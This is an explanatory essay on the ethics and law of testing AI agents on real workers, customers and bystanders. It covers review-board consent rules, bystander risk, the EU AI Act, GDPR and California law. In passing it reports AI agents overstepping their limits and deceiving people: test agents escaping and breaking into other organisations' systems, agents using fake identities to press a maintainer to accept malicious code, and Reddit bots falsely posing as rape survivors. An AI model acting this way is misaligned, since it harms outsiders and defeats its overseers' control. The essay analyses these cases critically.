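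If no exemption applies, the researchers need each subject's informed consent unless the board waives it. To do that, the board has to find and document that the study meets five conditions:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If it uses identifiable private information, they could not practicably use that information in a form that hides who the people are.
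4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive more information afterwards.

Minimal risk means harm or discomfort that is neither more likely nor more severe than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. John List pointed to these waivers when he defended experiments without consent. A study does not meet the second condition merely because asking for consent would be a nuisance or would make the data slightly worse, although boards have to decide for themselves how much worse is too much.

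Even if a board waives consent, it can approve the study only if the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Under the rule, the board should leave the long-range effects of applying that knowledge out of this assessment. It could therefore object to the way an AI manager treats the baristas, but not to the chance that a successful test would lead to human managers losing their jobs elsewhere.

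### A supplier, a barista and a customer

No board is known to have ruled on an AI-run café. The analysis below covers how the rule would probably apply, and a real board might disagree with parts of it. It assumes that a university with a federal grant runs the café and wants to publish general findings on how AI managers behave.

#### The supplier

When the agent emails a bakery to cancel an order, the researchers learn whether it can correct its own mistake, and perhaps how late the bakery accepts changes. Neither fact is about the person who reads the email, so that person is probably not a human subject. Nelson gave the workshop a harsher example. A professor of organisational behaviour sent letters to 200 leading restaurants in one city with an invented story about a diner who got severe food poisoning, to see how the management would respond. A chef or waiter could have lost their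 job because of the letters. Nelson still listed the study among those that would not ordinarily count as research on human subjects.

If the researchers started to analyse how irritated the baker's replies became, they would then be studying the baker, through messages that their own software sent. A board could well waive consent for that, but it would normally expect the researchers to give the baker an explanation afterwards, which the baker would not otherwise get.

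#### The barista

The barista is much more clearly a subject. The university has changed the barista's surroundings for research purposes by putting an AI in charge of their working day, and it studies the results. The university would also need identifiable private information, since nobody can judge whether Luna was right to recommend a dismissal in San Francisco without reading the worker's attendance record.

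Neither of the closest exemptions applies. Working under an AI manager for months is not brief, and losing a job can have lasting effects. A waiver of consent would probably not be justified either, because the researchers can practicably ask a handful of employees for their consent, and those employees already know that an AI is in charge.

So the university would need the baristas' consent. The rule requires it to tell subjects that they can refuse or drop out at any time without losing benefits to which they are otherwise entitled. But a barista whose only possible manager is the agent cannot leave the study without leaving the job. The university could offer to put anyone who withdraws under a human manager, or to keep paying them for a while. The rule also requires extra safeguards where subjects are likely to be vulnerable to undue influence, and gives economically disadvantaged people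 as an example.

#### The customer

Someone who buys a coffee and leaves is not a research subject if the researchers keep only the day's sales total, because they learn nothing about that person from it. Someone who picks up the café's telephone and talks to the agent is a subject, at least if the researchers study the recording. The conversation might qualify for the interview exemption once the researchers remove names and other identifying details. If it didn't, the study could plausibly meet the risk requirement for a waiver of consent, but the researchers would struggle to show that asking for consent was impracticable, since the agent could ask at the start of the call.

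| Person | Human subject? | Exempt? | Consent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's employee | Probably not, unless the researchers study the person's reactions | Does not arise | Not required | Bystander, whom the rule hardly mentions |
| Barista | Yes | No | Required; a waiver would probably fail | Participant with a right to refuse |
| Customer who buys a coffee | No, if only totals are kept | Does not arise | Not required | Bystander |
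| Customer who phones the agent | Yes, if the researchers study the call | Possibly | Required if not exempt, and easy to ask for | Participant, perhaps without board review |

Health services research raises a similar problem in "secret shopper" studies, in which researchers pose as patients and phone clinics to ask about appointments or prices. *Journalists, district attorneys and researchers* points out that receptionists could lose their jobs over what they say on the phone, although the study is about the clinic and they are not its subjects. British market research guidelines recommend protecting the identity of staff in such exercises, but health researchers don't widely follow these guidelines.

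### Whether boards should protect bystanders

The Canadian bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman came to this subject through gene therapy, which often uses modified viruses that can leave a patient's body and reach people who never joined the trial. His 2005 article *Medical research, risk, and bystanders* documented risks to outsiders from many kinds of research. As OHRP reports it, he defines bystander risk as the prospect of harm to identifiable people, other than the subjects, that results directly from the research activities and not from the knowledge they produce. This definition covers a baker's wasted morning but not the later unemployment of a café manager replaced by a better agent.

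A year later David Resnik and Richard Sharp argued that review boards should take such risks into account, because researchers, like everyone, have a general duty to avoid causing harm. They would have boards consider only people whom the research directly affects, which keeps the task manageable.

Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, agreed that bystanders need protection but thought review boards were the wrong bodies to provide it. He tested his view on an awkward case in which doctors at the University of Wisconsin wanted to give a dying patient a monkey's liver until a human one became available. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant might have introduced a new disease into the human population. The board limited itself to the patient's interests, but only after hearing that others had been alerted to the wider danger.

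Hausman, a philosopher, gave four reasons why review boards should not be responsible for protecting bystanders. First, how much risk bystanders should bear is a matter of public policy, and boards neither make policy nor coordinate their decisions. Second, much dangerous research has no human subjects, so boards never review it. Third, protecting bystanders may conflict with protecting subjects. Fourth, subjects have usually consented and bystanders have not, so the two groups need different standards, and he feared that a single committee would apply the same one to both.

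His point about research without human subjects matters most for AI. When the AI Security Institute's agents used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, the institute was studying the agents. Even under a rule like the American one, a board might never have seen the plan, because the test formally involved no human subjects. Requiring boards to weigh risks to bystanders doesn't protect bystanders in studies that boards never review. Nelson made the same point about his own examples at the 2021 workshop, saying that more than half fell outside the regulations.

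#### The Zika trial

The question became urgent in 2016, when American scientists proposed infecting healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to speed up work on a vaccine. Volunteers could have passed the virus on through sex, pregnancy or mosquitoes, and nobody knew how long they would stay infectious. The National Institutes of Health asked an outside panel for advice. According to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, the panel concluded that such a trial might be justifiable in principle, with adequate protection for volunteers and bystanders. It rejected the trial at that time because it was unclear whether the results would speed up a vaccine enough.

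Members of the panel then wrote about the general problem in the journal Science. *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018) describes risks to bystanders as a recurring question that existing regulation handles poorly. Seema Shah, who had chaired the panel, said that at present "no one is on the hook". Under the paper's proposal, as summarised in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, funding agencies would keep a national list of reviewers, including ethicists, scientists and patient representatives. They would call on a small group of these reviewers when a research proposal posed substantial risk to bystanders who could not protect themselves, or when its risks were contentious and its value to society depended heavily on circumstances. The group would publish its opinion.

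This avoids Hausman's complaint about local boards making policy, and it suits medicine, where a few large agencies pay for much of the research. It would help less with AI-run shops, because a company that pays for its own experiment would have to convene the reviewers who might stop it.

#### What HHS's advisers recommend

SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS on research with people, takes a position closer to Resnik and Sharp's in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). It found that boards already regularly consider risks to outsiders, although the Common Rule barely mentions such risks beyond a duty to report unanticipated problems that involve risks to "subjects or others". It recommends that boards identify these risks and try to minimise them, but only when they exceed minimal risk and follow directly from the research.

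A bakery's extra emails would not meet that threshold, since most people who work in an office deal with worse. A campaign by invented people to get malicious code into a maintainer's project probably would. The threshold is sensible for one study at a time, but it doesn't account for how many people are affected. An agent can bother thousands of people without causing any of them more than an ordinary annoyance.

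By 2021 the two camps had moved closer together. Hausman still considered his objections powerful, but he told the workshop that there was no obvious alternative to the boards. Kimmelman wanted boards to step in only if no competent body was already managing the risk. Resnik worried that if boards refused the job, universities' lawyers would take it over and block research to protect their employers.

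### Whether bystanders can be owed consent

Being asked for consent lets people decide which risks to take and alerts them to take precautions. Bystanders often get neither benefit, so some writers think researchers should ask them, or at least their communities, before an infection study begins. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* reports this view and notes that researchers can instead cut the risk to outsiders to almost nothing by isolating volunteers, though this places a considerable burden on the volunteers.

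Asking everyone for consent can be impossible, because nobody can list in advance the people who will share a bus with an infected volunteer. Asking can also do harm, since a message to a volunteer's partner reveals that the volunteer is in a study. Requiring a bystander's consent also gives that person a veto. The lawyer and bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch told the workshop that the hardest cases are those where researchers know exactly who is at risk and must decide whether that person may keep someone else out of a trial.

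When researchers can't ask bystanders for consent, there has to be some limit on the risk they may impose. The Zika panel wanted that risk close to zero. Fernandez Lynch thought this went too far, because it would protect bystanders better than participants enrolled under a waiver of consent, who may face minimal risk. She saw a case for treating the two groups alike, and Shah likewise saw no good moral distinction between a bystander and a participant who hasn't consented. Fernandez Lynch also offered a looser standard from accident law, under which people may expose others to risk without asking as long as they behave reasonably, as drivers do every day. Which standard is right depends on whether research deserves stricter treatment than driving, and current regulation assumes that it does.

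Most of these difficulties are specific to infectious disease, and they mostly disappear when the risk arrives by email. An agent that emails a bakery already has its address, so the first message can say that an AI is placing the order as part of a test and name a person to contact. If the bakery refused, the café would lose one supplier, but nobody would be kept out of a medical trial. An experimenter who doesn't want to ask for consent therefore can't claim that asking is impossible.

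### The Ottawa Statement

Researchers who randomise whole groups have had to decide more precisely who is in a study. In a cluster trial, the unit that gets the treatment may be a village, a school or a hospital ward, and some people in it never meet a researcher. The Ottawa Statement, a set of guidelines that Charles Weijer and colleagues published in 2012, counts a person as a participant if at least one of the following is true:

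- The person is the intended recipient of an experimental or control intervention.
- The person is the direct target of an experimental or control change to their environment.
- A researcher interacts with the person to collect data about them.
- A researcher obtains identifiable private information in order to collect data about the person.

The last two conditions are close to the Common Rule. The first two are broader, because they cover people even if nobody records anything about them. Suppose a trial teaches doctors on some wards a new way to prescribe. The doctors are participants because they receive the intervention, but their patients are participants only if the researchers also collect data about them.

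The difference would have mattered in Nairobi's water experiment. A tenant who lost water but was never interviewed might not be a human subject under the Common Rule. Under the Ottawa test, the tenant would probably be a participant, because the researchers' random draw changed the tenant's surroundings. Someone could object that the landlord was the direct target and the tenant only lived there. SACHRP's 2016 recommendation would avoid that dispute by counting people exposed to an intervention in a cluster trial as subjects, even if the researchers collect no data from them.

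The Ottawa test confirms that the café's baristas are participants. The baker who supplies the café is harder to classify. Mona writes to the bakery because the café needs bread, which makes the baker an incidental contact. But if the experimenters had the agent send a confused order to see how suppliers cope, the baker would be the intended recipient and so a participant, even if the email were identical.

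### Four studies that people objected to

#### Facebook, 2014

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds. It omitted some posts with positive words from one group's feeds and some with negative words from another's. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly gloomier posts themselves, a difference of about one emotional word in a thousand.

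The study appeared in 2014 with co-authors from Cornell University. Cornell's board had decided that no review was necessary because Facebook had run the experiment and the university's researcher had seen only results, not data on individuals. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule. Cornell's decision and Facebook's exemption were each defensible, but together they meant that no independent board examined an experiment on almost 700,000 people that university researchers had helped to design. The journal published an expression of concern about the lack of consent and of any chance to opt out. Facebook set up a stricter internal review process that autumn.

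#### The University of Minnesota, 2021

Two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. Under false names, they sent its maintainers a few small patches that looked helpful but contained flaws, which they intended to reveal before anyone merged the code. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) notes that the researchers neither informed the maintainers nor obtained proper approval first. The university's review board later concluded that the work was not research on human subjects.

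That is a natural reading of "about whom", since the paper was about how a project reviews code. But the maintainers objected to having spent their time on deliberately bad work. In April 2021, after further suspicious patches from the same research group, a senior maintainer stopped accepting contributions from the entire university. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Volunteers then rechecked more than 400 of the university's earlier contributions, which took them far more time than the original patches had. Nearly all of those contributions turned out to have been made in good faith.

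#### Princeton, 2021

Later that year, a team led from Princeton studied how websites handle requests under European and Californian privacy law. The team emailed website operators under invented names and asked how they would process a request for personal data. In some of the emails, it cited the Californian statute and demanded a reply within 45 days. Many recipients ran small sites that the law did not cover. They thought they were about to be sued, and some paid for legal advice.

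Princeton's board reviewed the plan beforehand and found that it was not research on human subjects, because the questions concerned websites' practices. In December the lead researcher, Jonathan Mayer, stopped the study and apologised. The team wrote again to tell recipients to ignore the first email, and promised to delete the replies.

The Minnesota and Princeton studies show how badly the "about whom" test fits research by email. In both, the researchers chose people, deceived them and waited to see what they would do. The Ottawa test was written for cluster trials, but its first condition would have counted the maintainers and website operators as participants, because the researchers meant the messages for them.

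#### The University of Zurich, 2025

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from Zurich had AI-run accounts join in without disclosing that they were AI. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release. For each comment, language models had written sixteen candidate replies and another model had picked the most promising. In some cases, the system had also guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

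Nearly two-thirds of the comments appealed to personal experience, which language models do not have. According to Sen and colleagues, some of the accounts claimed to be rape survivors or therapists.

The ethics committee of the university's arts and social sciences faculty had assessed the project in April 2024. It called this part exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The committee's advice was not binding, and the moderators said the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The Common Rule is stronger on this point, because an American board can require changes to a study it reviews or refuse it.

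The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. Jaidka and Ahmed later analysed the comments, which the first team could get only by deceiving people. They needed no board approval for this analysis because software had written the comments and the comments identified no living person.

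### The objection to comparing two policies

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, defended the Facebook experiment in 2014. She argued that a board could properly have approved it with a waiver of consent, and that the company was constantly changing its feed without getting anyone's consent or trying to learn how the changes affected people. She suspected that the public objected to Facebook comparing versions of the feed, not to what happened to anyone in the experiment.

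She and her colleagues later tested this in 16 studies with nearly 6,000 people, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). In one scenario, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow safety precautions when inserting a tube into a vein. Some participants read that he had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, others that he put up posters, and others that he randomly assigned patients to doctors with the badges or rooms with the posters to find out which saved more lives. Participants rated the experiment as less appropriate than either policy, even though they considered both policies acceptable. The same pattern appeared in scenarios on other subjects, including poverty and self-driving cars.

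This result is a problem for the view that review boards merely express what the public wants. An official can adopt a policy on a guess without needing approval, but may face an outcry for testing it. Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn disputed how general the effect is. In their studies of corporate experiments, people disliked an experiment no more than the worse of the two policies in it. Meyer's group responded in 2020 with studies in which each person judged both policies and the experiment, and many still objected to the experiment while approving of both policies.

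Even if Meyer is right, her argument covers only experiments in which every arm would be acceptable as ordinary practice. It applies to the Philippine interview experiment, since employers already use both AI and human interviewers without asking applicants which they prefer. It hardly applies to the Minnesota, Princeton or Zurich studies, because nobody would accept sending flawed code to volunteers, frightening small websites with legal deadlines or inventing rape survivors as ordinary practice.

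AI-run shops fall between the two. Any owner may let an AI handle a café's ordering without an ethics board asking how this affects the bakery that supplies it. If that is acceptable, keeping careful records of the same arrangement doesn't seem to make it wrong. But if the AI kept sending the bakery "EMERGENCY" emails, an ordinary owner would want it to stop, while an experimenter would have a reason to let it continue and see what happens, even though the bakery never agreed to take part.

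## What the law asks of tests on workers and the public

In the United States, a review board's authority over an AI-run café depends largely on who pays for the research. Whether the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies depends on what the AI does, so a startup isn't exempt just because it spends its own money. But the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of its requirements for AI that manages workers.

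### Why hiring and firing count as high-risk

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify. At work, these include recruiting people, evaluating candidates, and deciding on working conditions, promotion or dismissal. They also include monitoring workers' performance and allocating tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. According to the Act's preamble, such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods, repeat old patterns of discrimination and intrude on privacy.

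The law firm Lewis Silkin notes in its summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk. Ordering eggs and napkins, as Mona did, is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and drawing up a rota that only matches shifts to people's free hours probably isn't either. But Mona also interviewed applicants and hired baristas, and those uses are on the list. The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but an agent that picks staff is very unlikely to qualify.

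The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. Andon Labs would probably have these duties for Mona because it built the agent on Google's model, and an employer's duties as well because it runs Mona in its own café. Under Article 26(7), an employer has to tell the affected workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system on them. The article doesn't give workers a veto or require the employer to say that the system is part of an experiment.

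### Testing on real people

Article 60 allows developers, under certain conditions, to test a high-risk system on real people before it meets all these requirements. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) lists employment and worker management among the areas the article covers.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* reproduces the amended rule. The tester writes a plan setting out the aims, methods, place, people and duration of the test, and submits it to the national authority that enforces the Act. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The tester also has to register the test and have either an establishment or a legal representative in the EU. A test can last six months, and the tester can extend it by another six after notifying the authority.

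Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The authority can inspect without warning. The tester must report serious incidents and is liable, under ordinary liability law, for damage the test causes. Article 60 also leaves in place any ethics review that other laws require.

The café in Stockholm opened in April 2026, before these rules applied. A similar café opening under Article 60 would have to end its test within a year, which is a short time to find out whether an agent can run a business. It would also struggle to meet the reversibility requirement, because even though an employer can take back a dismissal, a baker can't recover a morning spent sorting out cancelled orders.

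The consent rules are stricter than anything Andon Labs has publicly promised its staff. *Article 61* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the tester to obtain people's freely given, informed consent before they take part. They can refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. The tester must tell them how to ask for a decision by the system to be reversed or disregarded, and give them a dated copy of their consent. A worker whom an agent had recommended for dismissal could therefore ask the employer to disregard the recommendation.

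These rights belong to a "subject", whom the Act defines only as a person who participates in the test. A barista clearly participates. If a baker who receives the agent's emails also counts as a participant, the café would need the baker's documented consent before placing an order. An authority would probably not interpret the rule that way, and the baker would then have little more than a claim for damages.

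### What applies today

Under *Article 113*, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the duties for high-risk uses at work start on 2 December 2027. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, attributes the later date to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Rule in the AI Act | Whom it protects | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
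| Ban on inferring workers' emotions from biometric data, with medical and safety exceptions (Article 5) | Workers | 2 February 2025 |
| Notice that one is dealing with an AI (Article 50) | Anyone who interacts directly with an agent | 2 August 2026 |
| Plan, time limit and consent for real-world tests (Articles 60 and 61) | Subjects of the test | 2 August 2026 |
| Notice to workers (Article 26(7)) | Workers and their representatives | 2 December 2027 |
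| Risk management, logs and human oversight (Articles 9, 12 and 14) | Workers and applicants | 2 December 2027 |

The safeguards in the third row are weaker than they appear. Companies have a reason to use Article 60 because it lets them test systems that don't yet meet the high-risk duties. But nobody has to meet those duties until December 2027, so a company can apparently put an AI manager to work without a testing plan, a time limit or anyone's consent. The postponement also covers the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether Article 60 can bind anyone before then.

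Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, another law firm's summary, stresses that the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI was not postponed. Article 50 requires developers to design an agent so that people learn it is an AI no later than their first interaction, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. In Stockholm this should now protect job applicants, customers who call Mona and suppliers who receive its emails. If Luna had interviewed people there after August and not said it was an AI until somebody asked, Andon Labs would probably have broken the rule.

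Article 50 doesn't require the agent to add that it is part of a test. It also may not cover the police clerk who processed Mona's application for outdoor seating, because reading a submitted form is not obviously a direct interaction with the system that filled it in.

Sweden would have to enforce the rule against the café. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, its AI Office supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. The notice adds that enforcement depends on member states giving these authorities enough resources.

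### The research exemption

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, but this exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. According to the preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research.

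Andon Labs could argue that Mona exists solely for research, since the café loses money and the company describes it as a test. The argument is doubtful, because Mona also manages a business that sells coffee to the public. If the argument succeeded, the Act would not apply to Mona at all, and suppliers would lose even their right under Article 50 to know that an AI is writing to them.

The exception for real-world testing is also narrower than it sounds. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. A company that opens a café to see what an agent does may not be checking compliance. It would then be using the system rather than testing it in the Act's sense, and the ordinary rules would apply as they come into force.

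*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes a medical AI that runs on live patient data in a hospital without showing its results to anyone. This may still count as real-world testing if the AI is doing the job it was built for, but purely technical checks may remain ordinary development.

#### The dispute over the summer 2026 incidents

The exemption became a practical problem after agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating both companies. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said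 such requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, quotes an unnamed Commission official. The official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

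On the wording alone, Scannell's argument is stronger than the Commission's. Article 2(8) stops protecting a developer when a model reaches the market or goes into service, and an escape is neither in the usual sense. The Commission's own *Scope and objectives* states without qualification that the Act does not apply to research and development before release. The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously help the Commission either, since neither company was testing a system for its intended purpose on the organisations its agents attacked.

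But the Commission may not need to win that argument. Both companies already sell powerful models in the EU, and the Act requires developers of such models to assess and reduce serious risks. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

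The Act is harder to apply to models that a company never releases. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that it may still cover them, and notes that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. The law firm Weil explains in its guide, *Are you a GPAI model provider*, that the Act generally excludes models used only internally, as long as they aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect individuals' rights. A model that breaks into a platform holding users' data might fail the last condition, which seems a stronger argument for applying the Act than comparing an escape to a product launch.

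Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of annual sales. A lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web that they can also be fined for refusing a request or giving misleading answers. The reported inquiries don't include the AI Security Institute's July test.

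### Decisions without a human, and cameras at work

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, still applies alongside the AI Act and already gives the baristas and applicants in Stockholm some of the protection that the AI Act has postponed. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision.

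Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. A café with a handful of applicants would struggle to show that automated rejections were necessary, because somebody at Andon Labs could read the interview transcripts. Consent is also a weak basis for an employer to rely on, because regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse.

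A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person signs off on it. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding on a loan. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation to dismiss someone could count if the human reviewer almost always follows it. Luna's recommendation in San Francisco would be a hard case, because the Andon Labs staff who reviewed it had also prompted it.

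The rule is clearer for delivery couriers and others who work through apps. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or end their work. A barista with an AI manager doesn't work through a platform, so the directive doesn't apply.

The GDPR also limits cameras. An employer needs a legitimate purpose, must show that filming is necessary for it, and must normally tell staff about the cameras. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights accepted ten days of secret filming at the tills of a Spanish supermarket, but only because the manager reasonably suspected serious theft. An agent that watched baristas all day to catch slow work would be much harder to justify. Luna can watch its shop's security cameras, but the shop is in California, so these European rules would not normally apply.

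### California

Employment in California is "at will" unless the parties agree otherwise, so an employer can end it at any time for any reason that isn't illegal. The worker dismissed from Andon Market in August therefore had no general right to have a human make the decision. The staff handbook that Luna forgot might have protected the worker more than any AI law, because California courts sometimes treat a written disciplinary procedure as an implied promise. Many employers prevent this by stating in the handbook that employment remains at will.

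Since October 2025, under state civil rights regulations, the ban on discrimination at work has explicitly covered automated systems, including those that only help a person decide. Employers with at least five staff must keep the related records for four years. These rules would matter if Luna's interviews had filtered out older applicants, for example, but they don't stop an employer from letting an agent reject people for lacking retail experience.

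A second set of regulations, from the state's privacy agency, is closer to the European rules. Businesses that already use automated technology to hire people, assign work or dismiss people have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to tell people in advance, explain decisions on request and, in many cases, let people opt out. But the regulations cover mainly companies with annual revenue above roughly $26 million or data on very large numbers of people, so a small testing firm may not be covered. They also don't apply when a human reviewer understands the system's output, considers other relevant information and has the power to change the decision.

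The legislature tried to go further in 2025 with SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and required a human to review the evidence when they relied mainly on one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements were too broad and would cover harmless tools. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026. A bill passed that year would normally take effect only in January 2027, too late for the worker at Andon Market. SB 7 might not have changed that outcome either, since people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation.

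California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, is narrower than Article 50. It forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. It was written for public websites and social networks, so it probably doesn't cover emails to suppliers or phone interviews with applicants. Not telling applicants that Luna was an AI may have been unfair to them without breaking this law.

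Cameras are also less restricted than in Europe. State law bars employers from filming staff in toilets and changing rooms, but an ordinary camera over a shop floor is generally lawful. Audio recording is more restricted, because everyone in a confidential conversation must consent to it first. A customer on Luna's corded telephone therefore has a right to know about a recording, though not necessarily about the experiment.

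### People with no contract

Suppliers, officials and strangers who receive an agent's emails have few rights designed for their situation. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, many of them should be told that they are dealing with an AI. If the experimenter keeps their names and messages, the GDPR also lets them ask for a copy and, in some cases, object to further use. Neither law generally requires the experimenter to ask them before the agent writes. Rules on junk email don't solve this, because they mostly cover advertising, and the email an agent sent Rob Pike at Christmas was a thank-you note.

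When an agent does something worse, the people affected have to rely on older laws. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm that compared the summer's incidents, lists breach of a platform's terms, unauthorised access to computers and misrepresentation as possible grounds for legal action. Bot Mutiny reports that a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

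These grounds suit companies better than individuals. GitHub could enforce its terms after the AI Security Institute's agent broke them, but the agent had not broken any terms set by the software maintainer it tried to deceive. A claim for misrepresentation usually requires that someone relied on the lie and lost something as a result. The maintainer refused the malicious code, so the maintainer probably had no claim for misrepresentation either.

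Smaller burdens are even less likely to reach a court. A baker who loses twenty minutes to "EMERGENCY" emails won't hire a lawyer.

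## What is owed to workers, customers and outsiders

It can be wrong to impose a loss on someone even when the loss is too small to take to court. Willison found the Stockholm café interesting and often funny, but in May 2026 he wrote that he did not think it ethical to run experiments that affect real-world systems and "steal time from people". He objected that suppliers and police clerks had to deal with the agent's mistakes without having agreed to take part.

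Willison had made a similar argument the previous December, after an AI Village agent emailed Rob Pike. He objected to letting agents email strangers without human review, because he thought taking up a stranger's time should remain "a uniquely human decision". He thought AI Village's blog missed the point by dwelling on the errors in its agents' emails, since agents will obviously make mistakes. The agent had found Pike's address, which he presumably hadn't shared to invite such messages, by adding ".patch" to the web address of a change he had made to a software project, which reveals the author's email.

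Willison objects to both the lost time and the lack of a human decision, and human approval mainly addresses the latter. It makes a person answerable for the message and should stop some of the worst ones. But if somebody at AI Village had read the email to Pike and sent it anyway, Pike would have lost the same time and still would not have consented to take part.

"Steal" is a strong word for an unwanted email, which the recipient can delete. It better fits the police clerk, who can't delete an application for outdoor seating, and the wholesaler, who can't safely ignore a cancellation.

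### The replies from AI Village and Andon Labs

Adam Binksmith of AI Village replied that the project's aim is to learn how well agents do real tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organising an event, and that agents can't do these without contact with the real world. He also thought the emails had wasted very little time.

Agents need contact with people for such tasks, but mostly with people who expect and welcome it, such as staff at venues that advertise rooms for hire or at companies that print T-shirts. The email thanking Rob Pike was not needed to organise an event. AI Village later required staff approval before its agents approached anyone, and the project carried on, which suggests that unapproved emails were never essential to it.

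Binksmith is probably right about the time, but he conceded that people had reacted more negatively than his team would have predicted. Experimenters who don't ask for consent have to guess what other people will mind, and his team guessed wrong even after almost nine months of running agents in public.

Andon Labs defends its San Francisco shop on the grounds that "this future is coming regardless", as it wrote in a launch post quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*. The company would rather run such a shop first, while watching every interaction and measuring how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold. Lukas Petersson told Fortune that he expects companies with no human staff to undercut existing ones, so he thinks there may not be much time to find the faults.

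Suppose an agent's ordering mistakes waste two hours of suppliers' time a week at every café that uses it. A six-month test in one café would waste 52 hours. Ten thousand cafés with the same fault would waste 20,000 hours every week. If the test leads a developer to fix the fault, the time lost in the test seems well worth it.

The argument gets weaker as the test goes on, though. The first "EMERGENCY" email revealed something about the agent, and the next few showed that sending them was a habit. By the fiftieth, suppliers would be losing time to a fault that Andon Labs already understood. A lab that relies on this defence therefore has a reason to fix or block a fault once there is nothing more to learn from it.

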